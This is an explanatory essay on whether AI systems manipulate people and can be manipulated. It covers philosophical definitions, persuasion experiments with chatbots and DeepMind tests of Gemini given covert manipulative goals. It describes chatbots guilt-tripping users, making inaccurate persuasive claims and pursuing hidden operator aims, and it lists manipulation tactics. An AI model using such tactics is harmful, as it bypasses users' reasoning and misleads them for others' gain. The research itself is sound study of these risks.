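# Can AI systems manipulate people, and can machines without feelings be manipulated?

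## What manipulation means and what it means to have feelings

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or corrupting the target's reasoning. Nearly everyone accepts giving people reasons and condemns forcing them, and manipulation falls somewhere in between. Philosophers seldom studied everyday manipulation in its own right until recently, and much of the current interest comes from worries about online platforms. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, widen the subject because they both send emotionally charged messages to people and receive them from people and other programs.

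An invented example illustrates manipulation by a chatbot and manipulation of one. A woman tells a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend, that she is going to bed. The chatbot replies that it waited all day for her, that the evenings are long when she leaves, and that it supposes it will just sit there alone. She feels bad and stays another half hour. The next day, a programmer sends the same message, word for word, to a customer-service chatbot that has just announced the end of a session. That chatbot apologises and keeps the session open.

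Did the companion chatbot manipulate the woman, even if it had no plan and felt no loneliness? Did the programmer manipulate the assistant, even if it felt no guilt? The answers depend heavily on what "manipulation" and "feelings" mean, and people use both words loosely.

### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, distinguish the main kinds of influence with the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. She can argue that shoppers stay out longer in summer, so late shifts would bring more commissions. She can also offer overtime pay. Both are rational persuasion because the team can see what she is doing, weigh it and say no. If she threatens to fire them or puts a gun to their heads, she coerces them by removing every acceptable alternative. Coercion still leaves their judgement intact,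 since they know why they are staying late.

Suppose now that the manager has no power to fire anybody and only claims to. The team then acts on a false belief, and the manager has deceived them. Susser and colleagues treat deception as one of several tools of manipulation, because true statements can also steer people. A surgeon who tells patients that 90% survive an operation will probably get more of them to agree than one who says that 10% die. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry revised by the philosopher Robert Noggle in March 2026, uses this example to raise the problem of nudges. A nudge is a way of arranging choices that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or changing the costs much. The standard example is putting salad at eye level in a cafeteria.

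Some defenders of nudging make the weak argument that deliberately placing an item at eye level cannot be manipulative because something has to be there. A man on a packed subway train will inevitably bump into somebody, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door. Susser and colleagues propose that a nudge is manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. They consider nutrition labels clearly not manipulative, but are less sure about Minnesota telling its citizens that 90% of them pay their taxes, a true statement whose purpose may have been hidden.

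The chatbot's plea is not coercion, since the woman can close the app. It is harder to say why it is not rational persuasion. A friend's loneliness is a good reason to stay up a little longer, and an appeal to emotion is not always a trick. Graphic warnings about smoking appeal to fear, and a parent who asks a child to imagine being treated the same way appeals to sympathy, yet few people would call either manipulation. Any useful definition has to show how the chatbot's message differs from these appeals.

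### Three rival definitions

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The target is unaware of it, or could not easily become aware of it because it exploits assumptions that are usually safe. For example, a man who loves martinis but ought not to drink might have friends who parade martinis in front of him. They are tempting him openly, and if he gives in, the choice is still his. Other friends, knowing that he worries about his weight, might quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them. These friends are manipulating him, even though they steer him towards what he himself thinks best.

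If manipulation is hidden influence, an open guilt trip is not manipulation. It is coercion if the target cannot resist it, and if she can but doesn't, a bad reason has moved her. This division seems too simple, since most guilt is neither irresistible nor much like a reason. But the definition does cover some versions of the chatbot case. The woman can see the message but may not see why it exists. Smokers can roughly guess why there are ugly pictures on cigarette packets, but if the alcohol lobby had secretly bribed officials to put them there to turn smokers into drinkers, the influence would count as hidden. Similarly, a woman who takes the chatbot's plea as a sign of a friend's loneliness is under hidden influence if the real explanation is that the company profits from long sessions. A user who knows how the company makes its money and stays anyway is not under hidden influence.

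Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be hidden. He borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York, knowing how guilty this will make her, and she cancels the trip. The father hides nothing, yet this still looks like manipulation. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to stay hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would stop being a manipulator the moment the buyer noticed, so whether he manipulated anyone would depend on the buyer's alertness or luck.

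The salesman is the weaker of Klenk's two cases. Susser and colleagues use "manipulation" as a success word, like "deceiving" but unlike "lying", so it applies only when the attempt works. They use a separate term, "manipulative practices", for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate. The salesman engages in a manipulative practice even if it fails. Their only answer to the case of the father is to insist that he does not manipulate his daughter.

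In a 1996 paper, Noggle argued that beliefs, desires and emotions each have norms, and that manipulation is the attempt to make somebody's mental states fall short of them. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand, and emotions should fit the situation. Guilt trips are among the clearest examples of manipulation because they produce misplaced or excessive guilt. On this view, the chatbot's message looks manipulative whether or not the woman sees through it. It encourages her to believe that somebody is waiting in the dark, which may well be false, and to feel more guilt than going to bed warrants.

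In Noggle's version of the faulty-state definition, the manipulator must regard the induced state as faulty, while other philosophers hold that it must in fact be faulty. The father in Barnhill's story sincerely thinks that his daughter ought to feel guilty, so on Noggle's version he is not manipulating her. A chatbot may have no view about how much guilt is appropriate. Anyone applying the faulty-state definition to AI systems therefore has to use the factual standard or consider the views of the people who built the system.

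The definition also does not easily cover pressure. Nagging and emotional blackmail can work on a person who has no false beliefs or inappropriate emotions and just wants it to stop. In 2025 Noggle widened his account to include such cases, arguing that manipulation induces a mistake and that acting against one's own better judgement is a mistake too. He concedes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that it remains to be seen whether this will convince anyone. If a user knows that a chatbot is not lonely and that she needs to sleep, but stays because leaving feels unkind, the chatbot has manipulated her on the wider account but not on the hidden-influence account.

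Klenk's own definition concerns only the influencer. Somebody acts manipulatively if two conditions hold:

- they aim to get the target to do, think or feel something by some method;
- they disregard whether that method reveals to the target any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

On Klenk's account, a manipulator picks whatever works, and it is a coincidence if that happens to be a good argument. Klenk first called this carelessness, but he renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators take great pains. The plea at bedtime easily counts as manipulation if the chatbot produces it because such pleas keep people talking, whether or not the woman notices and whether or not her guilt is fitting.

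The drawback of Klenk's account is that it is broad. He accepts that a politician who argues soundly, but only because sound arguments happen to win votes, acts manipulatively. He also accepts that parents manipulate small children all the time, which is tolerable because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition. The breadth is more awkward for AI systems. If developers train a chatbot to produce whatever users rate highly, even its most careful and accurate explanation might count as manipulation, because high ratings explain why the chatbot produced it. Klenk lists the risk of counting too much generative AI as manipulative among the problems he has yet to solve.

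Experimenters have mostly declined to choose between these definitions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or degrading a person's capacity to reason. It cites both Klenk and Susser and adds Noggle's phrase about a faulty mental state. Combining them hides a real philosophical disagreement, but it may be good enough for measurement, because the three definitions agree about the worst cases, in which somebody chooses a false, concealed appeal only because it works. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no strict definition, only clear examples and things that resemble them more or less closely. The bedtime plea closely resembles the clear examples, but the message to the customer-service assistant is much harder to place.

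### How developers build a language model

Whether a chatbot can manipulate without meaning to depends partly on where its sentences come from. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it on an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable.

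The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. If the next word was "lonely", the error is about 1.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.2, and about 0.7 if it gave it 0.5. Novels, letters and forum quarrels are full of people who make each other feel guilty, so a model that predicts such text well has learned how guilt trips work and how people tend to respond to them, without anyone having to write a rule about guilt.

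At this stage the model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on human ratings. In one common method, raters see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to score replies so that the gap between two scores predicts which reply a rater will prefer. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b))), where a and b are the replies' scores. This is about 73% when A scores one point higher. The developers then have the language model write many replies and adjust it towards the ones that score well. They also use other signals, including automatic checks and ratings by other models.

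This procedure does not guarantee that the score reflects what is good for the user. Raters may prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. A company could also replace the ratings with session length, and the same training process would then push the model towards whatever makes people stay longer.

The last ingredient is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the service's operator places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It gives the model more text to work from without changing any of the model's numbers, but it can change the model's behavior a great deal. Akbulut and colleagues used system prompts to give Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations with volunteers. In one condition, they also told the model to use specific manipulative cues (identifiable tactics). In another, they left the tactics to the model and told it not to invent misinformation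 or deceive.

### Whether a manipulator needs intentions or feelings

The bedtime plea could therefore have come about in several ways. The operator may have written a system prompt telling the chatbot to make departing users feel guilty, in which case a person intends the guilt and the chatbot is the instrument. Or the developers may have rewarded long sessions, and training may have reinforced pleading because it lengthened them, even if no one at the company thought of guilt. Or the model may have continued the conversation as a needy character in a novel would.

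Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires intent, since people expect accidents and hidden causes to shape their choices but do not expect deliberate meddling. On that view, the plea that emerged from training is manipulation only if somebody intended its influence to be hidden. Other philosophers require less. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to aim at getting one's way and be reckless about how. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and are plausibly a manipulative attempt to do so, although Joan does not consciously intend this. Small children also manipulate their parents before they can form very complicated plans.

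These examples loosen the requirement, but Joan and the children still have wishes. Klenk goes further and replaces intention with function. A subscription page that makes cancelling difficult has the function of locking customers in, which explains its design even if nobody set out to trap them. YouTube's "watch next" system has the function of keeping people watching, and whether it gives them reasons to watch doesn't affect what it selects. A chatbot that developers trained to prolong sessions also has such a function, so it can satisfy the indifference definition without any intention of its own. It can also satisfy the factual version of the faulty-state definition, if all that matters is which mental states its messages produce.

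The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out some compromises. One could say that machines manipulate in a looser sense or exert "manipulation-like" influence, or one could trace the manipulation back to designers who took too little care to prevent it. Much of this disagreement concerns blame. The plea has the same effect on the woman's bedtime whether or not we call it manipulation, and a researcher can count such pleas in transcripts without settling what the model intended. Akbulut and colleagues do roughly this, although their definition includes the word "deliberately". Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against manipulation than people ordinarily apply to one another.

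None of the three definitions requires the manipulator to have feelings. Iago only has to appear to love Othello. A guilt-tripper may be truly hurt, like the frightened father, or may be pretending. The chatbot's feelings could still matter indirectly, because they bear on whether the woman's guilt is misplaced. If the chatbot really was lonely all evening, then her belief was true, and some regret at leaving would be fitting. That would weaken the charge of manipulation on Noggle's account but not on Klenk's.

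### Three things that people call "feelings"

In everyday use, "feelings" covers at least three things that usually occur together in human beings. They need not occur together in a machine.

In the strict sense, "feelings" means the subjective experience of emotion, or what it is like to be ashamed or afraid. Whether any AI system has such experience is unsettled, and there is no agreed test for it. What a chatbot says about its own feelings is poor evidence either way, because its training text contains many human descriptions of emotion, and later training can teach it to claim or deny feelings.

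A functional emotion is an internal state that affects behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not the system experiences anything. Fear in an animal narrows attention and makes flight more likely, across many different dangers. If a language model had an internal state that arose in many kinds of threatening situation and made many kinds of output more fearful, it would have functional fear. Researchers can look for such a state by examining the model's internal activity, and can test it by altering that activity and observing how the replies change.

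A learned response to emotional language involves much less than a functional emotion. The model has learned that apologies follow reproaches, so it apologises. People do this too. A receptionist who says "I'm so sorry to hear that" forty times a day is not sorry every time. A functional emotion is more general, though the border is probably not sharp. A response that depends on particular wording and affects nothing beyond the next sentence is only a learned response, while one that persists and changes unrelated decisions begins to look like a functional emotion.

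From the outside, it is hard to distinguish experience from a functional state or a well-learned habit of phrasing. Klenk (2025), in *Ethics of Generative AI*, opens with a woman in a café confiding in an AI companion, an old friend who "responds with measured empathy". That response is compatible with all three. So is the behaviour of the customer-service assistant that apologised and kept the session open. Its behaviour shows at most that it responds to reproachful language, and even establishing that would require a comparison with a neutral request, because the assistant might have stayed for anyone who asked.

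The definitions of manipulation also apply differently to the assistant than to the woman. Hidden influence is influence outside the target's conscious awareness, and it is unclear how that applies to something that may have no conscious awareness. Noggle's account requires the target to have mental states that can go wrong. An assistant without feelings cannot have misplaced guilt, but it might still have something like a false belief that a customer is in distress, or give too much weight to an irrelevant sentence. Klenk's account can classify what the programmer did as manipulative, provided that a chatbot can have reasons. It cannot establish that the assistant was manipulated because, as Klenk notes, it is a theory of manipulative action and leaves open what it is to be manipulated. Some people hold that only something with real feelings can be emotionally manipulated. On that view,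 the programmer's message could never succeed as emotional manipulation, even if it always got the assistant to do what the programmer wanted.

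## How conversation with an AI changes beliefs

The best-supported explanation of how AI changes beliefs is that a language model quickly supplies many relevant factual claims and has an answer to each objection. It needs no special knowledge of the person's personality. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he opposes a higher minimum wage because it would close small shops. A friend who disagreed might remember one or two relevant statistics. A chatbot told to change his mind can reply within a second with five claims about shops, prices and jobs in places that raised their minimum wage. If he objects that his own town is poorer than those places, it can produce five more claims about poor towns.

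Most of the evidence comes from experiments with the same basic design. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rate it again. A control group chats about something neutral or not at all. The effect is the difference in points between the two groups' average final ratings. Because the effect compares averages, 10 points could mean that a few people moved a lot or that nearly everybody moved a little, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides.

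### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments of this kind, published in *Science* in 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 42,357 people in Britain, many of whom took part more than once. A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shifted opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted it by 3.6 points more than that. The difference fits the idea that answering objections matters, but a nine-minute conversation also contains far more material than a short message. In a smaller American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

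Hackenburg and his co-authors also randomly gave the models one of eight instructions about how to argue, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to use "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing. The instruction to provide plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the bare instruction.

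The researchers then used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in the conversations, and checked its counts against those of professional fact-checkers. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, and 75% among models that had been through their developers' own extensive training. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that storytelling and deep canvassing might work better when people use them than when chatbots do, so their result is not a general ranking of ways to persuade.

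Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Later training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

To study later training directly, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the reader's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. Two open models (models anyone can download and modify) shifted opinions by 7.3 points without this method and by 2.3 points more with it. The method made the smaller of the two at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that people with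 little computing power could build highly persuasive systems, which may be right, but the reward model that picked the small model's replies was itself a version of GPT-4o. The method added only 0.6 points to leading commercial models. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no detectable difference.

Personalizing messages added little to persuasion in the *Science* experiments, although many people worry more about AI's use of personal data than about its use of facts. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some tests also age, education, party and other details. Persuasion rose by only 0.43 points, from a base of 8.5. Argyle and colleagues likewise found no clear benefit from tailoring. The worry does have some support from Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), who found in *The potential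 of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that people rated AI-generated messages as more persuasive when they matched their politics, but people can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds.

These experiments measured only what a file on the listener adds, so they don't show that knowing the listener is useless. The man who opposes the minimum wage tells the chatbot why, and the chatbot can respond to his reasons with or without a file on him.

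### Contests with human persuaders

If supplying facts quickly persuades people, a language model should be more persuasive than most humans. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this with a quiz. They paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders for getting quiz takers to choose a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers followed the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for the wrong answer (45.7% against 35.4%). The human persuaders had a motive to try hard, but they were ordinary online participants with no particular talent for persuasion.

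In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked for people who could persuade better than AI. They ran four preregistered experiments, filing their plans before collecting data, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. The first three concerned ten British policy questions. The AIs were leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, instructed to argue from facts. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

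The human side started with 132 ordinary crowd workers. The researchers then held a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the best tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research each, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The third experiment brought in 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

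The AI shifted opinion by about 13 points compared with a neutral chat. No human group came close:

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected crowd workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

An average can hide a few unusually persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points. Their method pulls unusual scores towards the group average, which could make an exceptional person look more ordinary. But without that correction, only three of 318 scores were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

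In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and reread their old conversations alongside a record of how far each one had moved the listener. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. They became 1.0 point more persuasive, a gain that could easily be chance. The AI's lead fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points. (The starting figure is larger than the 4.6 in the table because it comes from the first experiment alone.)

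The 54% increase was only about 1.6 claims per conversation, so the debaters must have gone from roughly three claims to fewer than five, compared with about 37 for the AI.

The rules of the contest limited the human debaters. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, so even debaters who had done hours of research had to type everything out. They also couldn't start typing while their partners were writing. All the debates were in text and between strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may do better face to face, or with listeners who already know and trust them.

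### What happened when the AI had to slow down

In the first experiment, the debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. So in the second experiment the researchers added a version of the AI that worked at a human pace, with replies that averaged 55 words and arrived after about 92 seconds. These limits reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points. It then tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

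Chance decided which participants talked to the slower AI, so the restrictions very probably caused the drop. Conversations lasted about 6.5 turns with or without the restrictions, so people leaving early does not explain it. If the unrestricted AI had been winning mainly through better phrasing or greater patience, it should have kept much of its lead over the debaters when limited to short, slow messages, but the researchers detected no remaining lead.

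However, the restrictions changed length and speed at the same time. A short message has room for fewer claims, but also for less explanation and fewer examples. A wait of a minute and a half gives the listener time to think of objections, but also to get bored and look at something else. Either change alone might account for the whole drop, or the two might matter only in combination. Finding out would require two more groups, one that receives long replies slowly and another that receives short replies at once. Separating the effect of facts from that of length would also require replies of equal length, some with many claims and some with few.

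There is other evidence that the claims themselves matter. The restrictions cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of feeling understood fell by about 7. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of words. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that adjusting for emphatic and hedging words did not reduce the AI's lead in their data, which is evidence against Liu and colleagues' suggestion that models are more persuasive because their language expresses more conviction.

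The claims explanation fits less well with the tie between the slowed AI and the coached debaters. The slowed AI still made about 12 claims per conversation, while the debaters made fewer than five, so it should have won if only the number of claims mattered. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims better, or something else in their messages helped them.

### Why an earlier meta-analysis found no difference

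A year before these contests, the combined evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The pooled result was 0.02 in the AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093.

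The format of the older studies probably explains much of the contrast. In seven of the 12 comparisons, participants read a single message. A person can spend hours writing a persuasive paragraph without the reader noticing the delay. An AI can't fit 37 claims into a paragraph, or answer an objection that the reader has no chance to make. The single-message format therefore removes the AI's advantages in length and speed, and without them the AI could only tie with the debaters in 2026.

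The studies also used older models, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025. The studies measured different outcomes too, from whether people followed advice to how effective they thought a message was. About three quarters of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to any particular situation.

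Format cannot be the full explanation, because five of the 12 comparisons involved conversations. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for model and subject at the same time, conversations came out about half a standard deviation ahead of single messages. But they estimated five effects from 12 data points, and they warn that such an analysis may fit noise. The 2026 experiments are much better evidence about recent models that argue from facts in a text conversation, but the meta-analysis is still a good reason not to say that AI is more persuasive than people in general.

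### Votes, donations and petitions

People's opinions on policy are easier to shift than their votes. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature*. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president in 2024. Support for the model's candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points. Among 27 rhetorical strategies, supplying factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success, and discussing policy worked better than discussing personality. The effect was larger among people who opposed the model's candidate than among those who already supported that candidate.

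Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and the effects reached double digits. This may be because people already knew more about Trump than about the regulation of psychedelics. Similarly, in the 2026 contests, the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue.

Vargiu and Nai note that even 2 to 3 points is more than the average political advertisement achieves. The comparison slightly favors the chatbots, because an advertisement has to compete for attention, while these participants had signed up for an experiment. Nature Asia (2025) adds that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which may have put them on their guard. It is therefore hard to say whether the effect would be larger or smaller in a real campaign.

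The fourth of the 2026 experiments tested whether conversation could persuade people to give up a small amount of money, rather than just move a slider on a screen. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Each person first had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 professional canvassers, or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. More people gave after talking to Claude, and those who gave donated more.

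Claude had instructions to explain in concrete terms what an individual donation achieves, but evidence from petitions suggests that facts affect actions differently from opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The second experiment compared eight strategies, and giving facts about the issue changed opinions the most but was the least effective at getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an instruction that let the model mix all the strategies.

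Hackenburg and colleagues also report that the conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. They compared only 15 conditions in the first experiment and eight in the second, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But the separation is more believable because they also found that opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Facts seem to be more useful for winning over an opponent than for getting a supporter to act.

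### How long the changes last

In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after the same period. In the longest follow-up, researchers contacted participants from the contests with human experts again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the policy questions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

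The remaining effect suggests that some people had changed their views. People who had only been trying to please the researchers, or who had clicked without paying attention, would probably not still lean the same way most of a year later. But 1.9 points is a small effect, so a campaign that relied on one conversation per voter would do far better to hold it in the week before the election than in the previous winter.

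Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's influence shrank as the questions went on, while the human persuaders' did not. Liu and colleagues attribute this to quiz takers discovering that the AI was unreliable, which is unsurprising because it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. People might well come to trust a chatbot more if it were right about recipes and train times all year.

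### When a stream of facts becomes manipulation

When a chatbot persuades someone by supplying facts, that is reassuring only if the facts are true and the person has a real chance to weigh them. Under those conditions, it seems like rational persuasion, and far less sinister than playing on guilt or fear.

Many of the models' claims were inaccurate. In the *Science* experiments, an automated checker, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Accuracy fell in the conditions where persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was more persuasive than its predecessor and about 12.5 points less accurate. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, Hackenburg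 and colleagues estimate a shift of 15.9 points, with about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. Vargiu and Nai report that in Lin and colleagues' election experiments, models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models supporting left-leaning ones, even when instructed to stay factual.

These results don't show that falsehoods persuade better than truths. Telling one model to use fabricated information made it no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, the researchers also found no sign that false claims increased persuasion beyond adding to the total number of claims. Training open models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive. The most likely explanation for the inaccuracy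 is that a model pushed to produce dozens of claims runs out of accurate ones. If so, developers could make models both persuasive and accurate, but they would have to aim for accuracy separately.

Participants were poor at noticing when a persuader made false claims. In the 2026 contests, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims added about as much as true ones to participants' feeling that they had learned something. Participants may still have reasoned well. Someone who hears a specific, relevant statistic about shop closures and can't check it may reasonably shift their view a little towards it, even if it is false.

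On the factual version of the faulty-state definition, influence through false claims can count as manipulation even if no one meant to deceive, but the hidden-influence account requires someone to have an intention. A company that rewards a model for persuading people, knows this makes it less accurate and releases it anyway is at least reckless, though it might honestly deny wanting anyone to believe anything false.

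A chatbot can also mislead by selecting true facts. It could tell the man about every town where employment held up after a rise in the minimum wage and leave out every town where employment fell. A barrister does much the same, but the jury knows whose side she is on and then hears from the other barrister. If the man thinks he is getting a fair sample of the evidence, he will draw too strong a conclusion from it (a later section gives the mathematics). The same list of towns would be a fair answer if he had asked for the best case for a higher minimum wage. So whether the chatbot manipulates him by selecting facts depends partly on what he has reason to think he is getting.

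The number of claims raises a harder problem. A conversation with 37 claims in about 14 minutes contains more than two a minute, which is too fast for anyone to check them. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to this listener, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The first two look like rational persuasion, at least when the claims are true. The third looks more like bypassing judgement, because the listener responds to the length of the list rather than its content. The data do not distinguish between the three, so it is not yet possible to say whether the AI's main advantage is manipulative.

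Klenk's definition avoids the question, since it depends only on how the influencer chooses its method. The reward model in the *Science* experiments comes very close to his description of indifference, because it scored replies only by how far they would shift opinion. On his broad account, the chatbot would be acting manipulatively even if everything it said was true and fair. That judgment is easier to accept about the method than about a single conversation, because the same method would promote false or one-sided claims if they shifted opinion more. Hackenburg and colleagues cite some experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories and others in which they talked people into them.

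A further experiment could help show whether a chatbot persuades people with good reasons or by selecting what to tell them. In the studies of policy opinions, people heard one side of the case and then gave their rating. Researchers could then show them the strongest evidence the chatbot had left out, correct its false claims, and ask for a new rating. If a participant whom the chatbot had persuaded to favour a higher minimum wage still favoured it, the chatbot had probably given them reasons that could stand up to scrutiny. If they returned to their old opinion, the chatbot's choice of what to tell them was probably the main reason they had changed their mind.

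## Hidden aims and emotional pressure in AI conversations

A chatbot that argues for a higher minimum wage reveals its position in its first reply, but a chatbot that gives advice can hide its aim. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot which of two funds to put her savings in, and the operator has instructed it in the system prompt to steer customers towards the riskier fund, which earns the operator a higher fee. She sees only a friendly comparison. If a salesman had given her the same comparison, she would have taken his commission into account.

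The chatbot can pursue a hidden aim like this without lies or emotional appeals, by describing the risky fund's good years at length and its bad years briefly. On the hidden-influence definition, that is already manipulation. The operator could go further and tell the chatbot to frighten her about inflation, or to hint that cautious investors let their children down. To find out whether such tactics add anything, researchers have to measure both propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative cues, and efficacy, which is how far it changes what people believe or do. The evidence so far suggests that the two don't rise and fall together, and that a company therefore can't skip the expensive experiments on people and just count cues in transcripts before releasing a model.

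### The Google DeepMind experiments

Akbulut and colleagues measured both quantities in nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, investment and health in each of Britain, the United States and India. Participants first rated their opinion from 0 to 100, for instance on whether the police should use live facial recognition or which of two food supplements they preferred. In the investment experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. Participants then either had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro or turned over cards with short written arguments, before answering the same question again.

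The researchers also gave people chances to act. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. Investors could stake a small extra bonus on the mix of funds they had chosen, and people in the health experiments could give up some of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented, as participants learned at the end.

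About a third of the participants read the cards. Another third talked to the model with only a covert goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and the rest to the model with instructions to use manipulative cues as well. The researchers looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt;
- appeals to fear;
- maligning an out-group;
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user;
- casting doubt on the user's own perception;
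- false promises;
- pressure to conform;
- false urgency or scarcity.

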